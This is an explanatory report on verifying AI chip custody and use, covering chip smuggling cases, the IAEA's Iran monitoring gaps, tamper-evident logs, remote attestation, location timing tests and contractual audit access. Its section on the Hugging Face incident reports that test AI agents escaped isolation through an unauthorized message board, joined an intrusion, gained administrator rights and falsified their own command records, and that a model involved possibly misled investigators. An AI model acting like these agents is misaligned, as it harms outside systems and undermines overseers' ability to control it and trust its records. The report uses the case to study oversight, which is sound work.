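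Random checks can cover chips that no inspector is watching. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips on a register, and each year an authority selects one in a thousand and requires the owner to produce it. That makes 10,000 checks a year. If smugglers have diverted 2,000 chips, the chance of selecting at least one of them is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

in the first year and about 98% over two years. With only 200 missing chips, the chance is 18% in one year and 63% over five. A single missing chip could be an honest loss, so the authority would then need to check more of that owner's stock.

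The authority has to select from all chips, including those in transit, in storage, under repair or recorded as scrapped. If it exempted scrapped chips, a smuggler would record stolen ones as scrapped. Owners could keep dead chips until the authority has had a chance to select them, or have a witness confirm their destruction.

Baker and colleagues treat accounting for the use of known data centers as a separate task from making sure that nobody has a hidden one or a large scattered collection of chips. Chip custody mainly helps find hidden chips. But an authority cannot select a chip for inspection if it never entered the register, which is why the count at the factory matters so much.

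### The Super Micro and Hsu cases

In the American case against three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, the chain of custody allegedly broke after the buyer took delivery. According to iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*, prosecutors say that workers assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, and that the servers then went to the Southeast Asian company that had ordered them. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, while false documents named the Southeast Asian company as the final destination. Prosecutors also allege that members of the group deceived inspectors about where the servers were.

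The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They charged all three defendants with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with smuggling and defrauding the government.

Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom the indictment calls a broker and "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives his sentencing date as September 8, 2027. Co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for November 2, 2026. The third defendant,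 Ruei-Tsang Chang, was still a fugitive in October. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its policies.

In a smaller case, the shipping documents disguised the goods themselves. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu bought Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Prosecutors said the chips were to be shipped under descriptions such as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". An official checking such a declaration against a register of AI chips might have found no chips in it to look up.

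The payments were more revealing. The US attorney called Hsu's company a shell with virtually no assets and said more than $50 million had come from companies and people with ties to China. A supplier or bank that asked how such a company could afford them might have noticed the problem before the chips shipped. A custody system that tracks only the goods would not capture this evidence.

### What a gap in monitoring cost in Iran

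Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken account of monitored material or equipment between visits. In Iran, the IAEA lost it first for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the extra monitoring it had accepted in its 2015 nuclear deal, including at the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The agency's cameras ran for a time afterward, but Iran kept the recordings, and in June 2022 it had 27 of the cameras removed.

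The IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges and key parts Iran had made, and that it would not be able to restore it. In 2023, Iran let the agency install cameras at some workshops in Isfahan. The cameras could record new parts but not those made while nobody was filming. Centrifuge parts are a close parallel to AI chips because both are factory-made and small enough to hide, and inspectors cannot tell from the ones they are shown how many others exist.

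Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants almost daily and measured the uranium there. These visits stopped in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for up to 10 bombs if Iran chose to build them (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, 2025).

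After an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, Iran let inspectors back into undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran. But it kept them out of the bombed facilities, so they could not establish what had happened to the stockpile. Iran was also required to give the agency a special report on the location and condition of the material, and in November 2025 the agency was still asking for it.

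A year later, inspectors still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of its lower-enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's report of November 13, 2026, as described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Further attacks on nuclear facilities in a war that began in February 2026 have made it harder to account for the material. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

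The agency says it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of the uranium, though it has not accused Iran of diverting it. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile was still near Isfahan, but inspectors cannot certify its location on that basis. Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* quotes a report from that month in which the agency described checks on the uranium as "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice".

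The IAEA never had an account of the material at one Iranian enrichment plant. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Regulators would be in a similar position with a registered AI cluster until someone had visited it.

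With full access now, inspectors could start a new record of Iran's uranium, but they might not be able to account for everything in the old one. If they found 395 kilograms of the most highly enriched uranium, nearly 46 kilograms would be missing. That would contain about 27.5 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, which is more than the 25 kilograms at which the IAEA says it can no longer rule out a weapon. The bombing might have buried or scattered the missing material, or Iran might have moved it. To decide between these explanations, inspectors would depend heavily on records that Iran kept while they were away.

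Iran says inspections cannot return to normal while the United States threatens further attacks, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Whether or not that accusation is fair, governments may have similar fears about AI chips, because a precise, current list of where a country's chips are would help both inspectors and anyone planning to bomb or sabotage the chips.

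Inspectors could repair some gaps in custody more easily for chips than for uranium. If every chip was back in its rack and its identifier matched the register, they would again know where all the chips were, but not where they had been or what they had computed in the meantime. A month without monitoring could hide the entire 29-day example run, even if no chip left the building. Inspectors would need the operator's records to find out what happened in that month.

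### Making records hard to alter

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common standard, always produces a hash of 64 characters. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A verifier who has the hash of a log can therefore tell whether a file that arrives months later is the same log.

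Operators can also link the entries in a log by including each hash in the calculation of the next:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and n is the number of the entry. If someone changes entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. But an operator that controls the whole log can change entry 500 and recalculate the rest in seconds. The chain reveals such a change only if somebody else has a copy of a later hash to compare with the log.

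A timestamp service can receive a record's hash, add the time and sign both. The signature shows that the record existed by that time, but not when it was created. If a log says that a job ran on June 1 and the timestamp is from August 1, the operator had two months to invent the entry. With hourly timestamps, the operator would have about an hour.

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit or delete old ones. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to catch fraudulent website certificates. The entries form a tree of hashes, so a verifier can confirm that an entry is in a log of a million entries by checking about 20 hashes. Several organizations watch these logs and can compare what they receive, which makes it harder for a log's operator to show different versions to different people.

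A hash of a large file reveals practically nothing about its contents, so a company could give a foreign regulator hashes of its training logs every day without disclosing any code. If the contents are easy to guess, the company can add a random number before calculating the hash. If a disputed request for access then takes ten months, the regulator can still check the logs it receives against the earlier hashes. The company has to keep the logs, though, because nobody can reconstruct them from the hashes.

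Hashing and numbering the entries in a log does not show that they are true. If a technician writes "maintenance" next to chips that are training a model, the hash will protect the false entry just as well as a true one. Numbered entries can reveal that someone removed a page from the middle, but not that the operator never recorded a job. An inspector has to compare the log with records that the operator did not write, such as electricity bills or a customer's invoices. If the log shows an idle hall in a week when the power company's meter shows full load, the log is probably incomplete.

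### The records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety research organizations, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

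OpenAI supplied the investigators' main evidence, a copy of the message board and transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not question the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start as July 7, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from then or later.

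OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts on the first visit and some 200 more later. Its staff had selected them by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They traced only three of 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

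For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule, selecting 1,196 transcripts that came from the right dates and mentioned the message board's location. The investigators, who had proposed a similar rule, traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and matched six more to an agent. Since only one message went unmatched, the share of messages whose authors were missing from the set is probably below about 5%. OpenAI made both selections, but this time outsiders could understand the rule and test the result against a different record.

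That test assumes that the copy of the board was reliable. Agents had gained administrator rights over a system running the board's software by July 19, the day before OpenAI made the copy. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed many messages, but could not rule it out.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had made the record of a command or its result differ from what happened. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. System resets had also erased some activity, and some transcripts stopped early, so the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

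Hourly hashes held by an outside party could have shown whether anyone later changed the board. Hashes of a complete list of transcripts would have let the investigators draw their own sample on the first day instead of waiting for the third visit. But hashes would not have corrected the false commands, because the system originally recorded the false version. They also could not have recovered what the resets erased.

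Hugging Face had records that OpenAI did not control. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on July 13, and the transcripts match this. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

Even with good records, the investigators had to trust the AI agents that searched and summarized them, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

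The last attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and published their findings on August 26, 44 days after the last attack. They spent only six of the 28 days between the agreement and publication at OpenAI. During the rest, they requested fuller data, revised their drafts and dealt with OpenAI's comments and redactions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the basic scope and terms of the investigation, but the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

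This was fast compared with a ten-month treaty request, but it depended on a company choosing to cooperate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. If a company also gave an outsider a hash of each log entry on the day the entry was made, researchers who arrived weeks later could tell whether anyone had since rewritten the log.

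## Checking chips remotely: attestation and location tests

Hashes cannot stop an operator from writing a false log, so verifiers would like evidence from the chips rather than from the operator's staff. Two methods can provide some of this evidence over a network. In remote attestation, a chip sends a signed statement about its identity and the software it has loaded. In location verification, the verifier checks where the chip is, usually by timing a signal to it and back.

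### One attestation, step by step

Attestation relies on a pair of very long numbers called keys. A chip signs messages with its private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key, which can't produce signatures itself. During manufacture, the maker stores the private key in chip circuits designed never to reveal it. The maker also issues a certificate, a statement signed with its own key, confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

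Each time the chip starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, before running it. The chip stores these hashes, called measurements, in a record that software loaded later cannot change.

Suppose a verifier in Washington wants to check a chip near Bangkok.

1. The verifier picks a random number, the challenge, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs a message that contains the challenge and its measurements, and returns it with the certificate.
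3. The verifier checks the certificate with the maker's public key and the signature with the chip's public key.
4. The verifier confirms that the message contains the challenge it has just sent.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the values the maker has approved for that type of chip.

The signature in the second step is

signature = Sign(private key, measurements + challenge)

Suppose the challenge is 58201 and the hash of the approved firmware is 9f3a (the real numbers are much longer). The chip should sign "9f3a, 58201". If someone has altered the firmware, its hash will be different, perhaps 41c7, and will not be among the approved values. The operator cannot change 41c7 to 9f3a before sending the reply to the verifier, because the signature would no longer match the message. Nor can the operator reuse yesterday's valid reply, because it contains yesterday's challenge. A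 256-bit challenge can take about 10⁷⁷ different values, so in practice the verifier never sends the same one twice.

Nvidia offers a working version of attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring its data center chips. According to a May 2026 technical post from Nvidia, software on the customer's server collects the signed measurements and sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the values expected for each firmware build and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks.

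A regulator that did not want to rely on Nvidia's checks of its own chips could use another company's service. Intel (2026) describes one that can attest Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips together with the machine that hosts them, although the keys inside the chips would still come from Nvidia. Checking a whole rack is harder. A talk on Nvidia's attestation system at CC Summit (2026), a secure computing conference, listed the challenge of attesting dozens of processors and network switches as a single trusted system.

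### What a valid reply leaves open

A valid reply is good evidence that a particular genuine chip was switched on and had loaded approved firmware when the challenge arrived, which is much more than an inspector can learn from a label. Prosecutors say the Super Micro group staged non-working replicas for inspectors, and those replicas could not have signed a reply.

However, the reply reveals almost nothing about what the chip is doing. Nvidia's approved values describe firmware, which can be the same whether the chip is training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. To cover the customer's program too, an operator could run it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose contents other software on the machine cannot read. Scher and Thiergart suggest using one when governments test each other's AI models. The environment would run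 only code that both governments had approved, and measurements of the model would show whether the model being tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

Attestation also provides no evidence about chips that never reply. A silent chip might be broken, in storage or running in a country where it is not allowed. The verifier therefore needs a list of the chips that should reply, such as a register that tracks them as they change owners, and a rule for what happens when one does not.

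Finally, the verifier has to trust the maker. A dishonest maker could certify keys that are not in real chips or approve firmware that hides what a chip is doing. American regulators can investigate and punish Nvidia if it does this, which gives them some reason to accept its certificates. A Chinese verifier checking an American data center would have to trust a company that answers to the American government, and American officials would have the same problem with Huawei's chips.

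### Timing a reply

A verifier can also use the exchange to limit how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, so if the verifier sends the challenge from a landmark, a server whose position it knows, then

d ≤ ct ÷ 2

Here d is the distance from the landmark to the chip, c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and t is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply. Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling there and back. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. The challenge has to be unpredictable for this test too, because a chip that had it in advance could send its reply early.

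The limit is usually much larger than the true distance. Light travels through glass fiber at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and cables rarely run straight. Suppose a chip is 500 km from the landmark by air but 700 km by cable. The signal needs 7 milliseconds for the round trip, and the computers at either end might add one more. The verifier measures 8 milliseconds and can conclude only that the chip is within 1,200 km.

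Slow equipment and busy networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. A fast reply therefore proves that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away. So regulators should ask operators to show that their chips are in a permitted area, and should not expect the test to find chips in a forbidden one.

For a site near Bangkok, the difference between a 5-millisecond and a 10-millisecond reply could determine whether the test rules out China. If a chip replies to a landmark in Bangkok within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 km, so it cannot be in China, which is about 830 km from the city at its nearest point. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip could be in Kunming, a large Chinese city about 1,300 km away.

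A second landmark would narrow the area. If the same chip answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is within 1,200 km of Singapore as well as within 1,500 km of Bangkok. That rules out Kunming, which is too far from Singapore, and Jakarta, which is close enough to Singapore but too far from Bangkok. The chip could still be in southern Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore or southern Vietnam. More landmarks would narrow the area further, especially if some were close to the data centers the verifier wanted to check.

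Such tests can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The figure is reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes it from another news site. Even this accuracy would require very fast equipment, because each extra 0.2 milliseconds of delay adds 30 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. A verifier could often tell which country a chip was in, but not always, since central Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is only about 20 km from central Singapore.

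### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company described Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool for verifying the identity and location of customers' products. Customers are to use the results in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

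Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data center chips, about as many as three clusters of the size ByteDance planned in Malaysia would hold. Voltgrid News points out that nobody outside the company has checked this number and that Nvidia has not said how many of its chips are in use overall. Nvidia also has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a cloud company that refuses.

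It is not clear how the tool establishes location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses signal delays and telemetry, readings that servers send automatically. But according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not specified how it will verify location in audits. Nvidia's technical post from May covers inventories, health checks and attestation, but does not mention a timing test.

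BIS would need to know how Nvidia determines a chip's location before relying on the results. The technical post describes digital signatures only for the attestation evidence. The software that gathers everything else runs on a server the customer controls, and customers can group their machines by site on the service's map. If Nvidia took a chip's location from that grouping, an auditor would receive little more than the customer's declaration. A signed and timed reply would be much harder to falsify.

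The tool also attests only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It monitors but does not attest the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 chips that Alan Hao Hsu admitted smuggling. Intel's service does attest H100s, so the limit may not come from the hardware.

The servers that Moonshot allegedly used in Thailand contained Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. The provider might have used Fleet Intelligence to prove that the chips were genuine and in Thailand. But the American accusation is that a Chinese company used them there, and neither attestation nor a location test identifies the customer. These tools are much better suited to cases like Super Micro's, in which the servers allegedly left the country where the buyer said they were.

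### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop advanced AI chips from being smuggled. John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on competition with China, argues that Chinese AI still relies heavily on American technology and illicit purchases, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0.

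The Chip Security Act requires less tracking than many descriptions suggest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow someone to verify reliably, as far as practicable, whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits count. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown. The Commerce Secretary could waive some rules that threatened American competitiveness.

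Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an operator could prepare for them. She says she has no legal experience, but the objection is sound. If the department chose audits as the mechanism, it could fix much of this problem by requiring random visits in its rules.

By early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century. The version Eastland describes would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. If the act passed in December and the department used the full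 year allowed, the requirement might not take effect until the end of 2027.

Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, plans another that would go further, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Advanced chips would need a license to operate, verified before they could connect. This would partly solve the problem of silent chips, because an owner who avoided the check would lose the use of the chip, or at least its connection to others. It would also give whoever issued the licenses great power over other countries' computers.

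### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. Nvidia has decided to require foreign neoclouds to use a location tool, which makes it harder to argue that the bill's requirements are infeasible. However, a tool that works for cooperative customers may still fail against smugglers.

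Customers have reason to worry about privacy, because Fleet Intelligence reports how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how often they fail, and a competitor could learn a lot from that. Nvidia says the software cannot change anything on the server and collects only data about the machine, and it has published the source code so that customers can check. A regulator interested only in smuggling could use far less data. Scher and Thiergart note that an on-chip location check might reveal only a chip's general location. For example, the operator of a site near Bangkok could rule out China by disclosing only that its chips were within 750 km of the city.

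The security objection is that a feature built for regulators could give hackers or a foreign government a way in. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions, and its chief security officer argued that building in "kill switches" would help hostile actors. That argument is strong against remote shutdown and would apply to Foster's license. It is weaker against a location test, which only requires the chip to sign a random number and does not let the verifier control the chip. But any added software can contain mistakes, and a database of chip locations would need protection from spies.

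Critics object that foreign buyers may choose other suppliers if American chips come with tracking. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, compares the bill with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. The column also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

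The satellite case shows that export rules can drive customers away, although a license requirement is a much greater burden than a location check. Huawei's figures are weaker evidence because they are for sales inside China, where American rules already limit what Nvidia can sell. They are little help in predicting whether a cloud company in Malaysia would give up Nvidia's chips to avoid a tracking program.

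Three companies that develop tracking technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, predict that verification would increase sales by speeding up export approvals. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report, reports that they acknowledge they would benefit from the bill. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia and has less at stake, told Martin that he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. He also said that the new American rules on remote access already add a layer of compliance for vetted customers.

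### Checking the work itself

Verifiers can learn more about what chips compute from the electricity they use and the data they exchange. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at full power and 40% of peak speed uses about 4.9 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. If the operator has accounted for all but one gigawatt-hour of a site's electricity, the remainder was too little to complete that run on H100s. Verifiers can do this calculation without access to code, but the meter has to cover every electricity supply to the site, and newer chips do more work with the same energy.

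Inspectors cannot reliably tell forbidden work from permitted work by electricity use, because an operator can make training look like inference. They can learn much more from network traffic. Tapping a fiber-optic cable is simple, because a passive splitter can divert part of the light to a second cable without interrupting the connection. Stock exchanges and corporate security teams already record their traffic similarly. An AI company would object that the copied traffic includes its customers' data and perhaps its weights.

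A design that researchers circulated in 2026 tries to solve this problem for governments that do not trust each other's chips. The operator divides its chips into groups of a few hundred, and every cable leaving a group passes through a splitter that copies the light to the verifier's device. The device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes out of the building, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. Another splitter lets the operator see everything the device sends, so the operator can repeat the calculation and confirm that no secrets have leaked.

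Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching traffic to an isolated audit room in its own data center, and any other traffic will fail to match the hashes. If a sample contains a customer's question and the answer that was sent back, computers in the room put the question to the declared model and compare its answer with the recorded one. Each government brings its own computers to make the comparison, and the two sets must produce the same result. The verifier learns only whether the sample complied with the rules.

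The repeated answer has to match the original exactly, which is difficult because computers round numbers as they add them. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and AI chips may change the order depending on how many requests they process together. The operator would therefore have to record how many requests were in each batch and keep a few other settings fixed. Otherwise an honest operator might fail the test, or a dishonest one might blame rounding for a real difference.

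As with counting chips, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. If 3,000 random samples all match, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the records are false. But the samples cover only work that produced traffic. A group of chips could do something else between requests, so the verifier would also have to compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done in that time. The design also includes an optional memory test, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and asks for pieces of it at short notice. If the machine answers correctly and quickly enough, it has little room left for a hidden program.

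Training is harder to check than inference because the chips exchange so much data. Either the operator would have to put a single boundary around the whole training cluster, or the taps would have to handle the very fast links inside it, perhaps by recording random samples of the traffic.

Zero-knowledge proofs might one day make the audit room unnecessary. They let an operator prove which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. Such proofs already exist for models of moderate size, but they are slow. With zkLLM, one proof for a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 13 minutes on one chip.

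| Method | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Commercial services for recent Nvidia chips | Hardware secure enough against a hostile state |
| Location test | The timing method and software that reports location | A public account of how Nvidia verifies location |
| Power measurement | Ordinary meters | A reliable way to distinguish training from other work |
| Network taps | Splitters and commercial recording equipment | Simple devices that hash an AI cluster's traffic and that a state cannot subvert |
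| Repeated computation | Methods for exact repetition under controlled conditions | An audit room that rival governments accept |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Working systems for smaller models | Affordable proofs for the largest models |

The complete 2026 design is still a working draft, and nobody has installed it. Governments could add it to existing data centers without waiting for new AI chips. Arms-control researchers have spent decades trying to build electronics that two rival states both trust, with little success beyond very simple circuits. In the 2026 design, both sides need to trust only parts such as splitters and one-way optical links, which contain no software and are simple enough to examine. Each side uses its own computers for the rest.

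### Why someone still has to visit

A remote verifier cannot see a cable that the operator has not declared. The hashes from a network tap cover all of a group's traffic only if no other connection leaves the group. A power meter does not measure power from a generator on a different circuit. Someone therefore has to confirm on site that the devices are installed and wired as declared, and check again when the operator rebuilds the hall. For a computer in orbit, this inspection would have to happen before launch.

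An operator who physically possesses the hardware may also be able to undermine its protections, and Scher and Thiergart consider keeping a chip's private key secret the main security issue for location checks. One possible safeguard they describe is a secure processor that works alongside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In November 2024, they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed such enclosures as missing equipment.

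The 2026 design still requires people on site. It assumes that cameras, sensors or guards continuously watch the taps and audit equipment, and that inspectors occasionally examine random samples of the hardware. It relies on other methods to find undeclared data centers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in presenting its software as sufficient, but says it will continue to visit customers' sites to confirm that its products are still there.

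Remote checks can reduce the number of those visits and help inspectors decide where to look. Suppose a data center declares 10,000 chips and 60 of them fail to respond one morning. At the American supercomputing center's replacement rate, a site of this size would replace about 45 chips in a year, so inspectors would have reason to ask what happened. They could go straight to the racks or storage shelves where the operator says the 60 chips are. Without the remote results, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 16% chance of missing all 60.

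## Access secured by contract, license or market entry

An authority that cannot enter a foreign site can make access a condition of something it controls, such as an export license, a contract with a regulated company or the right to sell in its market. The operator can refuse but then loses that benefit. The host country can still keep foreign officials out, though a private auditor usually needs only the owner's permission.

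An operator that thinks only about money will let inspectors in if

cost of being inspected < chance of losing the benefit × value of the benefit

Suppose a data center in Asia expects to earn $500 million from chips that it can buy only from Nvidia, and believes there is a 20% chance that the American government would cut it off for refusing a visit. Its expected loss from refusing is $100 million. An honest operator will accept, because a visit costs far less in staff time and lost secrets. An operator whose records would expose a $300 million contract with a banned customer will refuse. The refusal is a warning sign, but officials still don't know what is in the building.

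| Arrangement | What triggers access | What outsiders may do | Cost of refusing | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU finance rules: contract clause | A bank relies on a cloud company for an important function | Inspect, audit and copy documents | The bank sues or leaves | The bank may be unable to leave |
| EU finance rules: direct oversight | EU supervisors designate the cloud company as critical | Demand information and inspect premises | Daily fines, and possibly the loss of bank customers | Visits outside the EU need consent |
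| US delisting law | A foreign company lists its shares in the United States | Inspect its auditor's files | A trading ban | Companies with sensitive files can delist |
| US drug law | A factory makes drugs for American patients | Inspect the factory | Its drugs can be stopped at the border | Patients may need the drugs |
| US data center authorization | A data center wants chips without a license for each order | Review the site | Loss of the authorization | Chips already delivered keep working |
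| Microsoft–G42 agreement | G42 wants American technology | Largely unpublished | Reportedly, damages through arbitration | Microsoft polices its own business partner |
| Embedded evaluators | An AI company invites them | Whatever the company agrees to | Bad publicity | The company can end the arrangement |

### Audit clauses in cloud contracts

A bank supervisor can walk into a bank, but the computers that run the bank may belong to a cloud company in another country. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, deals with this by restricting the contracts that banks, insurers and other financial firms may sign. If a cloud company supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to give the bank, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may also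 copy relevant documents on site. The contract must name the regions or countries where the cloud company will store and process data, and require the company to give notice before changing them.

If the provider turns inspectors away anyway, the bank can sue for breach of contract. The supervisor has usually not signed the contract, so whether it can sue in its own name depends on the contract's wording and governing law. Its real power is over the bank. DORA requires that banks be able to end a contract that prevents their supervisor from supervising them effectively, and as a last resort national authorities can order banks to suspend or stop using a critical provider. But the cloud company knows that a large bank may need a year or more to move its systems.

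Cloud companies with thousands of financial customers do not want each customer's auditors inspecting their buildings. DORA lets the two sides agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. Several banks can send one joint team, known as a pooled audit, and still decide what it asks. A certificate replaces the customers' visit with the opinion of an auditor hired by the provider. Under detailed EU rules, banks should therefore not rely on certificates alone over time for important functions. The difference between a pooled audit and a certificate would matter even more for AI oversight, because an ordinary security certificate covers safeguards such as door locks and passwords, not what a customer trained.

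DORA also gives EU supervisors direct authority over cloud companies that they designate as critical. In November 2025 they designated 19 providers, including units of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Equinix, which leases data center space. Under Article 31, financial firms may use a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. The provider does not have to move its servers, but supervisors can send demands to the local subsidiary, much as the European Commission sent demands to Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands.

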